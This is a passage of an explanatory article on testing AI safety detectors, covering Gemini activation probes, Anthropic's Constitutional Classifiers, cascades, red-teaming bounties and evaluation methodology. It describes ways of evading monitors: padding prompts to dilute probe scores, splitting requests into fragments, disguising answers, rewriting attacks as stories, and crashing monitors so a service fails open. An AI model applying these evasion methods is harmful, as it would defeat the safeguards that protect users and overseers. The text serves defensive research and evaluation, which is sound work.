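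The researchers made long harmless prompts by combining coding requests with related public code. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made long attacks in a similar way, putting the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

The table shows the results for both kinds of long prompt. The last column covers short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories to disguise them.

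| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Maximum probe with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
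| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 41.8% |

The results match the arithmetic of pooling described earlier. Averaging over the whole prompt hid almost every attack, and learned attention weights helped only a little. Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe raises too many alarms on long prompts, but in their results it flagged no harmless ones and missed most of the attacks. The 20-head probe, a version of MultiMax with 20 learned scores, caught every long attack but also flagged four out of five harmless prompts, which would make it useless in practice.

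The selected probe's short windows avoided both failures. Its 3.0 percent miss rate is uncertain because the test may have included only 231 attacks. The published percentages match whole numbers of attacks at that total, although the paper's appendices give 1,718 in one place and 436 in another. If there were 231, the probe missed 7 attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14. The true miss rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 6 percent, so the test doesn't establish that the probe is better than Flash on long prompts. The probe's improvement over the mean and attention probes is far too large to be chance.

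Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed more than half of the long attacks but only 11 percent of the short ones. This agrees with the loss of recall that Chen and colleagues measured in guard models.

Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. A probe needs the activations for every token, and the full set for prompts of up to a million tokens doesn't fit in the memory of the training chips, so the software has to keep moving data in and out. Because a probe reads the activations of one particular model, a developer would probably have to repeat this training for each new model.

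Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions. After about 2,500 designs, the search produced a probe that missed 4.8 percent of long attacks and flagged 1.7 percent of long harmless prompts. The search scored candidate designs partly on long prompts, which gave it some help in finding one that could handle them, although the paper presents the probe as having learned only from short text.

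### Rewritten attacks and the threshold

The selected probe missed 42 percent of the rewritten attacks, even though they were short. Another language model had checked that Gemini's answers to these attacks were still harmful, so the rewriting had not made the requests innocent. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". They cite recent arguments that robustness to such attacks is extremely hard to achieve and may be impossible.

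The rewriting wasn't very sophisticated. An earlier version gave the attacking model several turns and told it which attempts had failed, but this did no better than repeating the first attempt independently. A skilled person might do better than either.

A different threshold would not solve the problem. An earlier version of the study gave missed attacks a fifth as much weight. With that weighting, the selected design raised false alarms on 0.2 percent of short coding requests instead of 0.7 percent, but it missed 10 percent of attacks instead of 3 percent in long prompts, and 70 percent instead of 42 percent among the rewritten ones. On a service with 10 million short coding requests a day, the lower rate would still produce about 20,000 false alarms, compared with 70,000 at the higher rate.

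Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacking model's instructions, and at first counted a missing response as a successful attack. The search then began to produce prompts so long that they crashed the servers. The researchers fixed this by counting missing responses as failed attacks. An attacker could benefit from the same kind of crash in a live service that lets requests through when its monitor fails.

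### Combining cheap and costly stages

In a cascade, a cheap detector checks everything and passes some cases to a more expensive one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, express the cost per input as

C = C₁ + f · C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and *f* is the share of inputs that reach the second. If the first stage costs 0.1, the second costs 100 and 5 percent of inputs reach it, the average cost is 5.1. In their offline tests, cascades cut the cost more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy.

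A cascade can be slightly more accurate than its more compute-intensive second stage alone. When the two detectors make different mistakes, the first can clear harmless inputs that the second would have flagged. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that this may not hold against an attacker, who only has to get the weak first stage to classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence. If the first stage clears 10 percent of attacks, the whole system can't catch more than 90 percent, however good the second stage is. The researchers did not test attacks aimed at their own detectors.

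Dilution makes this weakness worse. If the lightweight first-stage probe averages over the whole prompt, padding can lower its score enough that the language model never checks the request. The probe's design therefore matters even when a strong language model runs after it.

The Gemini cascade sends a prompt to a language model only when the probe's result is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues report that the cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8 percent in one place and about 3 percent in another. The error bars for most of the cascades overlap, and the researchers plotted the results for many thresholds on the test data, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the reduction in cost.

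They also considered choosing at random between two sets of thresholds, which allows intermediate costs. This can help an attacker, because a prompt that fails once may succeed when repeated. The setting with the lowest error doesn't require a random choice.

OpenAI uses a different first stage. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, its first model checks only whether the text concerns a dangerous subject, such as biology. If it does, a second model that uses more compute evaluates the text. A topic filter doesn't have to recognise an attacker's intentions, but it sends every harmless question on the subject to the second stage.

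### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation of Anthropic's safeguards concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper focuses on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, because making one of these weapons takes many steps and someone without expertise would need detailed and reliable answers to many questions.

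The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses it to write training examples, which further processing translates, rewords and disguises. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another scores the answer after every token and stops it once the score passes a threshold. The system can't reverse a stop, so one mistaken high score can cut off a harmless answer.

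The paper's evidence comes mainly from two versions of the system:

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Base model for the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Subject | All four kinds of weapon | Chemical weapons |
| Test against attacks | Paid red-teaming | Automated attacks |
| Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

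Anthropic invited 405 people to find a jailbreak that would get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000. About 183 actively participated. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports showed answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of a model without safeguards. When the researchers required detail similar to that model's, no participant got answers to more than six.

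This is good evidence that the prototype was hard to break, but it refused nearly half of all traffic. The later version refused far fewer requests and increased computing costs by 23.7 percent. It blocked more than 95 percent of the automated attacks, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. The red-teamers had not attacked this version, so the paper doesn't show that a system with so few refusals could withstand thousands of hours of human effort. The increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points is based on only 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals.

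Some of the most successful reports exploited the automatic grader, a detector that responded too strongly to length. It compared each answer with a list of expected details, so participants could raise their scores by getting the model to write very long answers. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. None of the successful attacks, however, relied on many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

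A programming error caused the apparent universal jailbreak in one report. The system had continued to send up to 128 tokens after the output classifier raised an alarm, an error that a test of the classifier alone could not have found.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration with eight levels to the public. Anthropic's Jan Leike said that someone had passed all eight after about 300,000 messages and an estimated 3,700 hours of collective effort (The Decoder, 2025). As of 9 February 2025, nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) reports that a bounty programme for the first generation did find one, so an early result of "none found" can change as people keep trying.

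### Judging the question and the answer together

Further testing found two weaknesses in the first-generation classifiers. An attacker could split a request into harmless-looking fragments, scatter them through a longer prompt and have the model put them together. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question.

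These attacks can make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74 percent normally, 32 percent under one attack and 49 percent under another. The large difference between the two attacks worried Anthropic's researchers, because other attacks might weaken the model even less.

An exchange classifier replaced the separate classifiers. It checks the prompt first, then rereads it together with the answer as the model writes. Fragments in a prompt often become recognisable as harmful once the model starts to assemble them, and a disguised answer is easier to recognise next to the question. Both cases involve the same problem as harm spread across segments.

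The exchange classifier cost 50 percent more to run than the earlier pair, so the researchers built a cascade. Its first model screened every exchange and passed about 10 percent to a second model, which was about three times as expensive. If the second stage costs 1 per exchange, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77 percent of it. The total cost was 5.4 times lower than that of the single exchange classifier. A more efficient second-stage model accounted for a threefold reduction, and the cascade accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

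The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of the protected model. The probe sends 5.5 percent of exchanges to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines their logits as

0.55 · (probe logit) + 0.45 · (classifier logit).

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined logit is 0.65. Combining them helps because the probe and the classifier share fewer mistakes than two separate language models do.

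The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
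| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe with classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in added computing is large and unlikely to depend much on how it is measured. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1 percent to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker, because the red-teamers found few vulnerabilities. They found fewer than half as many per query in the exchange classifier as in the earlier pair. But if every query to either system had the same small chance of success, a difference at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. On the same assumption, an advantage this large over the earlier pair would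 occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. Even this comparison is rough, because Anthropic also changed the protected models, some of the questions and the rewards between programmes.

The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. Such a result needs caution. In the bounty programme for the two-stage cascade, no attack answered every question in as much detail as an unprotected model either. An earlier abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for the machine-learning conference ICLR, described that cascade as "production-grade". But experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

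The tests also provide little evidence about very long inputs. To compare probes on stored attacks, Anthropic's researchers cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens. The long harmless prompts in the Gemini tests were about 45 times that long on average. Anthropic's probe averages scores over a short stretch of text, which should limit dilution, but the paper doesn't report the probe's false alarms on prompts of several hundred thousand tokens.

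### What live traffic can measure

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This was a shadow deployment, in which a detector processes real messages and records its decisions without acting on them. The system would have refused 0.05 percent of exchanges. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, it would send 550,000 to the second stage and refuse 5,000.

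Anthropic's summary reports that the final system's refusal rate on harmless queries was 87 percent lower than the first generation's. The paper defines this rate as the share of all queries refused, so some of the refusals may have been correct. The 87 percent drop is measured from the 0.38 percent published in 2025. Anthropic's newer implementation of separate input and output classifiers refused only 0.073 percent of queries, and the final system's rate is about 32 percent lower than that. The two-stage cascade refused a smaller share than the final system.

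A low refusal rate shows that a safeguard interrupts few users, but not how many attacks it misses. Suppose 100 of the 10 million exchanges are harmful and the safeguard raises about 5,000 alarms. Catching 95 of the harmful exchanges instead of 50 would add only 45 alarms, a difference that ordinary changes in traffic could easily hide. To estimate recall, the operator would have to find missed attacks another way, such as having experts review a sample of the exchanges that raised no alarm. With only one harmful exchange in 100,000, a random sample would have to be enormous.

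Shadow deployment also deprives attackers of feedback, because someone whose prompt would have been blocked sees an ordinary answer and has no reason to change tactics. Once the system acts on its decisions, attackers can learn from each refusal. They could also try to increase the amount of computing it uses. Nearly all the computing goes to the second stage, which examines exchanges that look suspicious, so doubling the share of those exchanges would roughly double the total. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports no test of such an attack.

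Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but their study contains no live measurements. They calculated the error rates from stored prompts and don't give the thresholds used in the product. Their test sets did include samples of real user traffic, which makes the false positive rates on short coding requests more realistic than those on artificial examples.

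Outsiders can't check most of these results because the companies withhold attack prompts, thresholds and some training details that could help attackers. The companies also choose which systems to test and which results to publish. Both published unfavourable results, such as the 42 percent of rewritten attacks that the Gemini probe missed and the jailbreaks that outside experts found in Anthropic's cascade. This makes their accounts more credible but doesn't replace independent measurement.

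Anthropic's researchers thank government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States, and the research organisation FAR.AI, for red-teaming various versions of the system, but the paper doesn't report what each of them found. Kramár and colleagues repeated their comparison of probe designs on an open model, Gemma 2 9B, with public datasets, so outsiders can repeat the test. The ordinary attention probe did about as well as the best designs in that comparison. However, those datasets have no shift from short training examples to very long inputs, so they can't confirm the result that matters most for padding.

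## How to test a detector under saturation

Live traffic seldom comes with labels, so developers who want to know where a detector saturates have to prepare test inputs themselves. A sound test can follow five steps:

1. Fix the threshold and all other settings on data that the test will not use.
2. Measure both error rates on ordinary inputs, including mistyped ones.
3. Raise one kind of stress at a time until the error rates level off, and report both rates at every level.
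4. Let an attacker who knows the detector choose the inputs, and check that the attack itself works.
5. Report how many inputs received no verdict and how many trials lie behind each figure.

### Fixing the threshold first

The tester should keep the same threshold at every level of stress, as an operator would. Suppose harmful texts score about 0.9 and harmless ones 0.3 when short, but 0.4 and 0.1 when long. A tester who picks a new threshold for each length would find almost no errors. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the detector would miss nearly every long harmful text.

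Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold using only short prompts. They then tested the probes on long prompts, known jailbreaks and rewritten attacks, none of which had appeared in the training or validation data.

The test data should also come from different sources than the training data. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a probe to recognise malicious prompts, using about 168,000 texts from 29 public datasets. On new texts from the same datasets, its recall was 97.4 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent. They then tested the probe on whole datasets left out of training. On the seven that contained both harmful and harmless texts, recall was only 38.9 percent, even with the threshold reset for each dataset. A tester who trained on one source and drew the long texts from another could easily mistake this loss for an effect of length.

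### Raising one stress at a time

If a tester changes several things at once, they can't tell which one caused a rise in errors. The table shows what to hold constant for each kind of stress.

| Stress | What the tester raises | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Scale of the input values | The images or records being scaled |
| Length | Number of words | Harmful share |
| Dilution | Harmless words per harmful word | Total length |
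| Arrival rate | Messages per second | The messages and their order |

Length and dilution are the hardest to separate. A 200-word harmful request makes up 10 percent of a 2,000-word text. Padding the text to 20,000 words lowers that share to 1 percent, so length and dilution both change. The tester therefore needs a third text, with 2,000 harmful words out of 20,000, to match the harmful share of the first and the length of the second. Like the repeated samples that Chen and colleagues used, this control gives the detector extra chances to catch the harmful content.

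Doubling the stress at each step covers a wide range quickly, since seven doublings take an input from 256 words to 32,768. The tester should continue for a few steps after the results stop changing, because a detector can behave well at one level and badly at the next. In the earlier example of a two-class ReLU network, a tester who stopped at a scale of 5 would have seen suitably low confidence and missed the later rise to 0.999.

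To test the effect of arrival rate, the tester sends a set of messages slowly, then replays the same set at increasing speed. Apart from small rounding effects, any change in the verdicts must come from the load. Combining stresses is also useful once their separate effects are clear, because a detector that checks text in segments may handle long texts on an idle server and short texts on a busy one, but run out of time when many long texts arrive together.

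A detector's effect on the whole system needs its own score. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that flags an ordinary image just as the classifier is about to mislabel it. They count this as a false alarm for the detection task but as a correct intervention for the system. They also measure each monitor's time and memory use. For a detector that sends its alarms to reviewers, the system's score would be the share of harmful messages that a reviewer reads.

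### How an average can hide a collapse

Suppose a tester runs a detector on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts with the same mix of lengths.

| Words | Texts of each kind | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 700 | 95% | 1% |
| 1,024 | 200 | 90% | 1% |
| 4,096 | 80 | 80% | 1% |
| 32,768 | 20 | 5% | 0% |
| All lengths | 1,000 | 91% | 1% |

The detector would catch only 5 percent of requests from an attacker who pads each one to 32,768 words. Its overall recall is still 91 percent because only 2 percent of the texts are that long. The false positive rate of zero at that length doesn't show that the detector works there, because it has almost stopped raising alarms.

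The estimate is also rough because it rests on only 20 harmful texts at the greatest length. One detection in 20 is compatible with a true recall of about 0.1 to 25 percent. Using equal numbers of texts at every length would make the estimate more precise at the greatest length, where precision matters most.

### Baselines from typos and rounding errors

Some of the damage an attack does to a detector's performance might result from any change to the input, even one not designed to deceive the detector. To find out how much, the tester needs to know how the detector responds to such changes.

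David and colleagues added mistakes that a hurried typist might make, such as hitting a neighbouring key, misplacing a capital letter or ending a question with a full stop. They changed an average of 3.3 characters per message, mostly near the end. For a probe that reads only the last token of the message, recall at a false positive rate of 1 percent fell from 97.4 to 85.4 percent. No new threshold could restore both original error rates at once. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to about 0.993, so anyone who measured only AUROC would have missed most of the problem.

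If an attack that adds odd characters to a prompt lowers this probe's recall by 14 points, ordinary typos could account for 12 of those points. The right baseline also depends on the probe. The table shows how many percentage points of recall each probe design lost, again at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

| Tokens the probe reads | A few typos, mostly near the end | A typo in every second word |
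|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Last 16 tokens, averaged | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| All tokens, averaged after a small neural network | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, attention weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| All tokens, MultiMax | 0.5 | 3.9 |

A typo strongly changes the activations at the misspelt token, but less than 15 percent of the effect remains about ten tokens later. A few typos near the end therefore harm a probe that reads only the last token. The probe that averages over all tokens equally is the least affected by typos near the end, but the most affected by typos throughout the message.

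The typos mostly left the meaning intact. A language model compared 594 pairs of answers, each with one answer to a clean prompt and one to its mistyped version, and judged that the answering model had understood both prompts as the same request in 94.6 percent of pairs. Some of the lost recall may still come from requests that the typos made unclear, especially when every second word had a typo.

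Rounding gives a much smaller baseline. Servers process messages in batches, and batch size can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounded result. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three language models to recognise spam and the sentiment of film reviews, then compared their verdicts on the same inputs across different batch sizes and number formats.

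When the probes read the prompt, 0.076 percent of verdicts changed, compared with 2.8 percent when they read the 20th token of the model's output. Most of the changes at the 20th token happened because rounding had altered a token the model generated, after which the two runs continued differently. Verdicts changed in 12.9 percent of cases where the text had diverged and in about 0.15 percent where it had stayed the same.

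Accuracy at the 20th token changed by only 0.31 percentage points, because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts input by input. Suppose a detector runs twice on the same 1,000 harmful messages, and the second time it misses 30 that it caught before and catches 28 that it missed. Recall falls by 0.2 points, which random variation could explain. If it instead misses 30 that it caught before and catches no new ones, something has pushed the scores towards "safe".

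This baseline is especially useful in tests of arrival rate, because a busy server may form larger batches. If a higher arrival rate changes several percent of the verdicts on prompts, the cause is more likely to be timeouts or lost text than rounding. Khatri tested only batches of 4 to 16 on two fairly easy tasks, and expects safety probes with strict thresholds to be more sensitive. Testers can measure their own baseline by running the same inputs more than once under the settings they plan to use.

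### Checking that the attack works

If an attack fails, the detector may be robust or the attack may be faulty. Carlini and colleagues recommend removing the attack's size limit to find out which. An attacker who can change every pixel without limit can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so the attack should succeed every time. If it doesn't, it is faulty. A limit of 0.5 per pixel value is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey, so it should already reduce the classifier to guessing. The success rate should also never fall as the limit rises.

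An attacker with no limits could get past a text detector by replacing a request for malware with a cake recipe. The detector would be right to call the recipe safe, so this success confirms only that the attack's search works. The attacker must also be able to delete text, because no amount of added content can make a monotone classifier change its verdict from malicious to safe. An attack that can only add content should therefore fail at any budget.

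Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes of the permitted size on each input. If these find errors that the attack missed, the attack needs work. Doubling the number of search steps should not find more errors either. For example, in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) report that a network trained with an unusually strong penalty on large weights still classified 7.1 percent of images correctly after a five-step attack, compared with 0.12 percent for a network without the penalty. After 100 steps, the accuracy of the network with the penalty was below 0.1 percent, so its apparent advantage had come from stopping the attack too early.

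Attack software can also report a successful attack as a failure. According to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), four widely used attack libraries returned the last image their search tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier.

Testers can also understate the danger when they combine results from several attacks. Suppose each of 100 attacks fools the detector on a different 1 percent of inputs. The best single attack has a success rate of 1 percent, but an attacker who tries all 100 succeeds on every input. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, therefore recommends finding the worst result for each input before averaging across inputs. In a saturation test, the tester would try several lengths, positions and kinds of padding for each harmful request, and count the request as missed if any combination gets through.

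### When confidence rounds to exactly 1

Saturated scores can make an attack fail for purely numerical reasons. With two labels and a margin of 17, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−17)), and e^(−17) is about 0.00000004. The next 32-bit floating-point number after 1 is about 1.00000012, so the computer rounds 1.00000004 down to 1. The computed confidence is then exactly 1, as it is for any larger margin.

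Many attacks follow the gradient of the loss −ln *p*, where *p* is the confidence in the correct label. The loss changes with the margin at a rate of *p* − 1. Once *p* has rounded to 1, this rate and the gradient for every pixel are exactly zero. The attack then stops, as it does against image defences that round pixel values, even if a small change to the input would alter the verdict. When a softmax compares separate logits, the gradient terms for the losing classes can stay above zero until the margin reaches roughly 90 to 100, but they are extremely small.

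Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed the problem on a published image defence. The gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, so a standard attack did little. When they divided all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's decisions, the same attack worked much better.

Croce and Hein proposed a loss that stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a positive constant. It divides the difference between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 30 and the others have 10 and 5, the ratio is 20/25, or 0.8, and it stays 0.8 if every logit is 100 times as large. They included this loss in AutoAttack and tested over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. All but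 two were less robust than their papers had reported, and for 13 of them the accuracy under attack was more than 10 percentage points lower. The ratio requires at least three classes, so for a detector with only "safe" and "unsafe", a tester can instead attack the difference between the two logits directly.

Ordinary networks can have the same problem even when no defence has been added. Lee and Chandrakasan tested a CIFAR-10 classifier that classified 28.7 percent of images correctly under a one-step attack. When they adjusted the attack to avoid near-zero losses, the figure fell to 9.9 percent. With the same adjustment to an attack with many steps, it fell from 6.3 to 0.1 percent.

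Rounding also affects tests that involve no attacker, because it gives different inputs the same score. Suppose three harmful texts have margins of 40, 30 and 25, and three harmless ones have margins of 22, 20 and 18. Every harmful text has a larger margin than every harmless one, so ranking by margin gives an AUROC of 1. But all six confidences round to 1, so ranking by confidence ties every pair and gives an AUROC of 0.5, and no confidence threshold can separate the two groups.

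Testers can avoid this by recording the margin. Recording the confidence in "safe" would also preserve the order, because 32-bit numbers are spaced much more finely near 0 than near 1. In smaller number formats, the problem starts at smaller margins. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that Khatri tested, a margin of about 6 is enough to round the confidence to 1.

### Inputs without a verdict

Under heavy stress, a detector may return malformed text, exceed its time limit or fail to return a score. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts at the maximum length. The detector flags 400 of the harmful texts and 20 of the harmless ones, and gives no verdict on 300 of each. Its error rates depend on how the tester counts the missing verdicts.

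| Missing verdicts count as | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, as in a system that fails open | 40% | 2% |
| Alarms, as in a system that fails closed | 70% | 32% |
| Nothing, because the tester leaves them out | 57% | 3% |

An operator could run the systems in the first two rows but not the one in the third, because a real system has to do something with every input. A tester should report the number of missing verdicts at each level, along with the time limit and hardware, so that readers can work out the rates for their own systems.

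Leaving out results can be reasonable when the failure is unrelated to the question. In the typo study, the language model that compared the answers refused to judge 6 of 600 pairs, all based on a single prompt about biosecurity. Khatri excluded one model in a 16-bit format because its activations exceeded the largest number the format could hold, which left 80 percent of the stored data unusable. In a saturation test, however, missing verdicts will often be concentrated at the highest stress levels, which the tester wants to measure.

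An unusable number can also let an input through without an error message. Software marks such a value as "not a number", and in most programming languages, testing whether it is greater than a threshold returns "false". A rule that raises an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold would therefore not raise one, and the system would fail open even if its designers meant it to fail closed.

### What 300 trials without a failure can establish

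Suppose a detector catches all of 300 harmful texts drawn at random. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)^300. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent, so the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true miss rate is no higher than that. For other sample sizes with no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of texts.

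The calculation requires independent trials from the same source as the inputs the detector will receive. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests provide much less information than 300 separate requests. The result applies only to the stress level tested, so 300 successes at 256 words do not limit the possible failure rate at 32,768 words.

Testing a detector on random inputs puts no limit on its miss rate against an attacker who chooses the inputs. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past the detector. A test with 300 random wordings would miss this weakness 97 percent of the time. An attacker who finds one of those wordings can use it in every message, and the detector will miss them all.

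*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much longer run without a failure. An automated attacker tried to make a model reveal secrets, adapting its attempts to the defence's responses over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter that checked the model's answers with ordinary program code let no secrets through in 15,000 attempts.

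If those attempts had been independent random draws, the failure rate would be at most 0.02 percent with 95 percent confidence. But the attacker built new attempts on earlier ones, so that bound doesn't apply. The result is stronger evidence than 15,000 attempts from a fixed list would be, because the attacker could learn from its failures. Another attacker with different ideas might still succeed.

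### Fixed test sets, adaptive attacks, people and proofs

The tests differ in what a good result establishes and in what a bad one does.

| Test | If the detector does badly | If the detector does well |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | It misses known kinds of input | It can handle these inputs, but new ones remain untested |
| Automated adaptive attack | Failures exist, at a known computing cost | This search found nothing within its budget |
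| Human red-teaming | People can find failures in the hours recorded | These people found nothing in that time |
| Proof | The detector may be weak, or the proof method too imprecise | No input in the stated set can change the result |

Fixed test sets are easy to run and repeat, so they are useful for comparing versions of a detector or measuring error rates at each level of stress. They are a poor guide to how a detector will perform under attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The tests did not involve saturation, but they show how far a result from fixed attacks can be from the worst case.

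Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. In one comparison, people succeeded in every scenario while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. For images, simple gradient searches find errors much better than people do, but automated searches are slower and less reliable for text. One well-known method uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, 256,000 in total, to find a string of 20 tokens. People can try a completely different idea after a few failures, but their skill varies, and a large competition is expensive to repeat for every new version of a detector.

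An automated attacker needs to know whether each attempt worked. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) notes that an attacker who sees only a model's ordinary answers may be unable to tell, so its test gave the attacking model a separate judge that reported which attempts had succeeded. A real attacker might not have such help, but giving the attacker too much information is less likely to overstate a detector's robustness than giving too little. A judge can make mistakes, so Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that the attacks had not merely exploited the scoring.

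Adapting an attack to a defence can exceed a tester's budget. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) uses only attackers who know the defence they face, and it states openly that adapting the attack to one defence was beyond its budget. Otherwise, readers could have mistaken a low success rate from an attack that ignored the defence for evidence of robustness.

A proof doesn't depend on anyone's skill at finding attacks, but it holds only for the specified inputs and changes. On those inputs, the detector's worst-case performance lies between its measured performance under attack and the performance the proof guarantees. Stronger attacks can narrow this range from above, and more precise proofs can narrow it from below.
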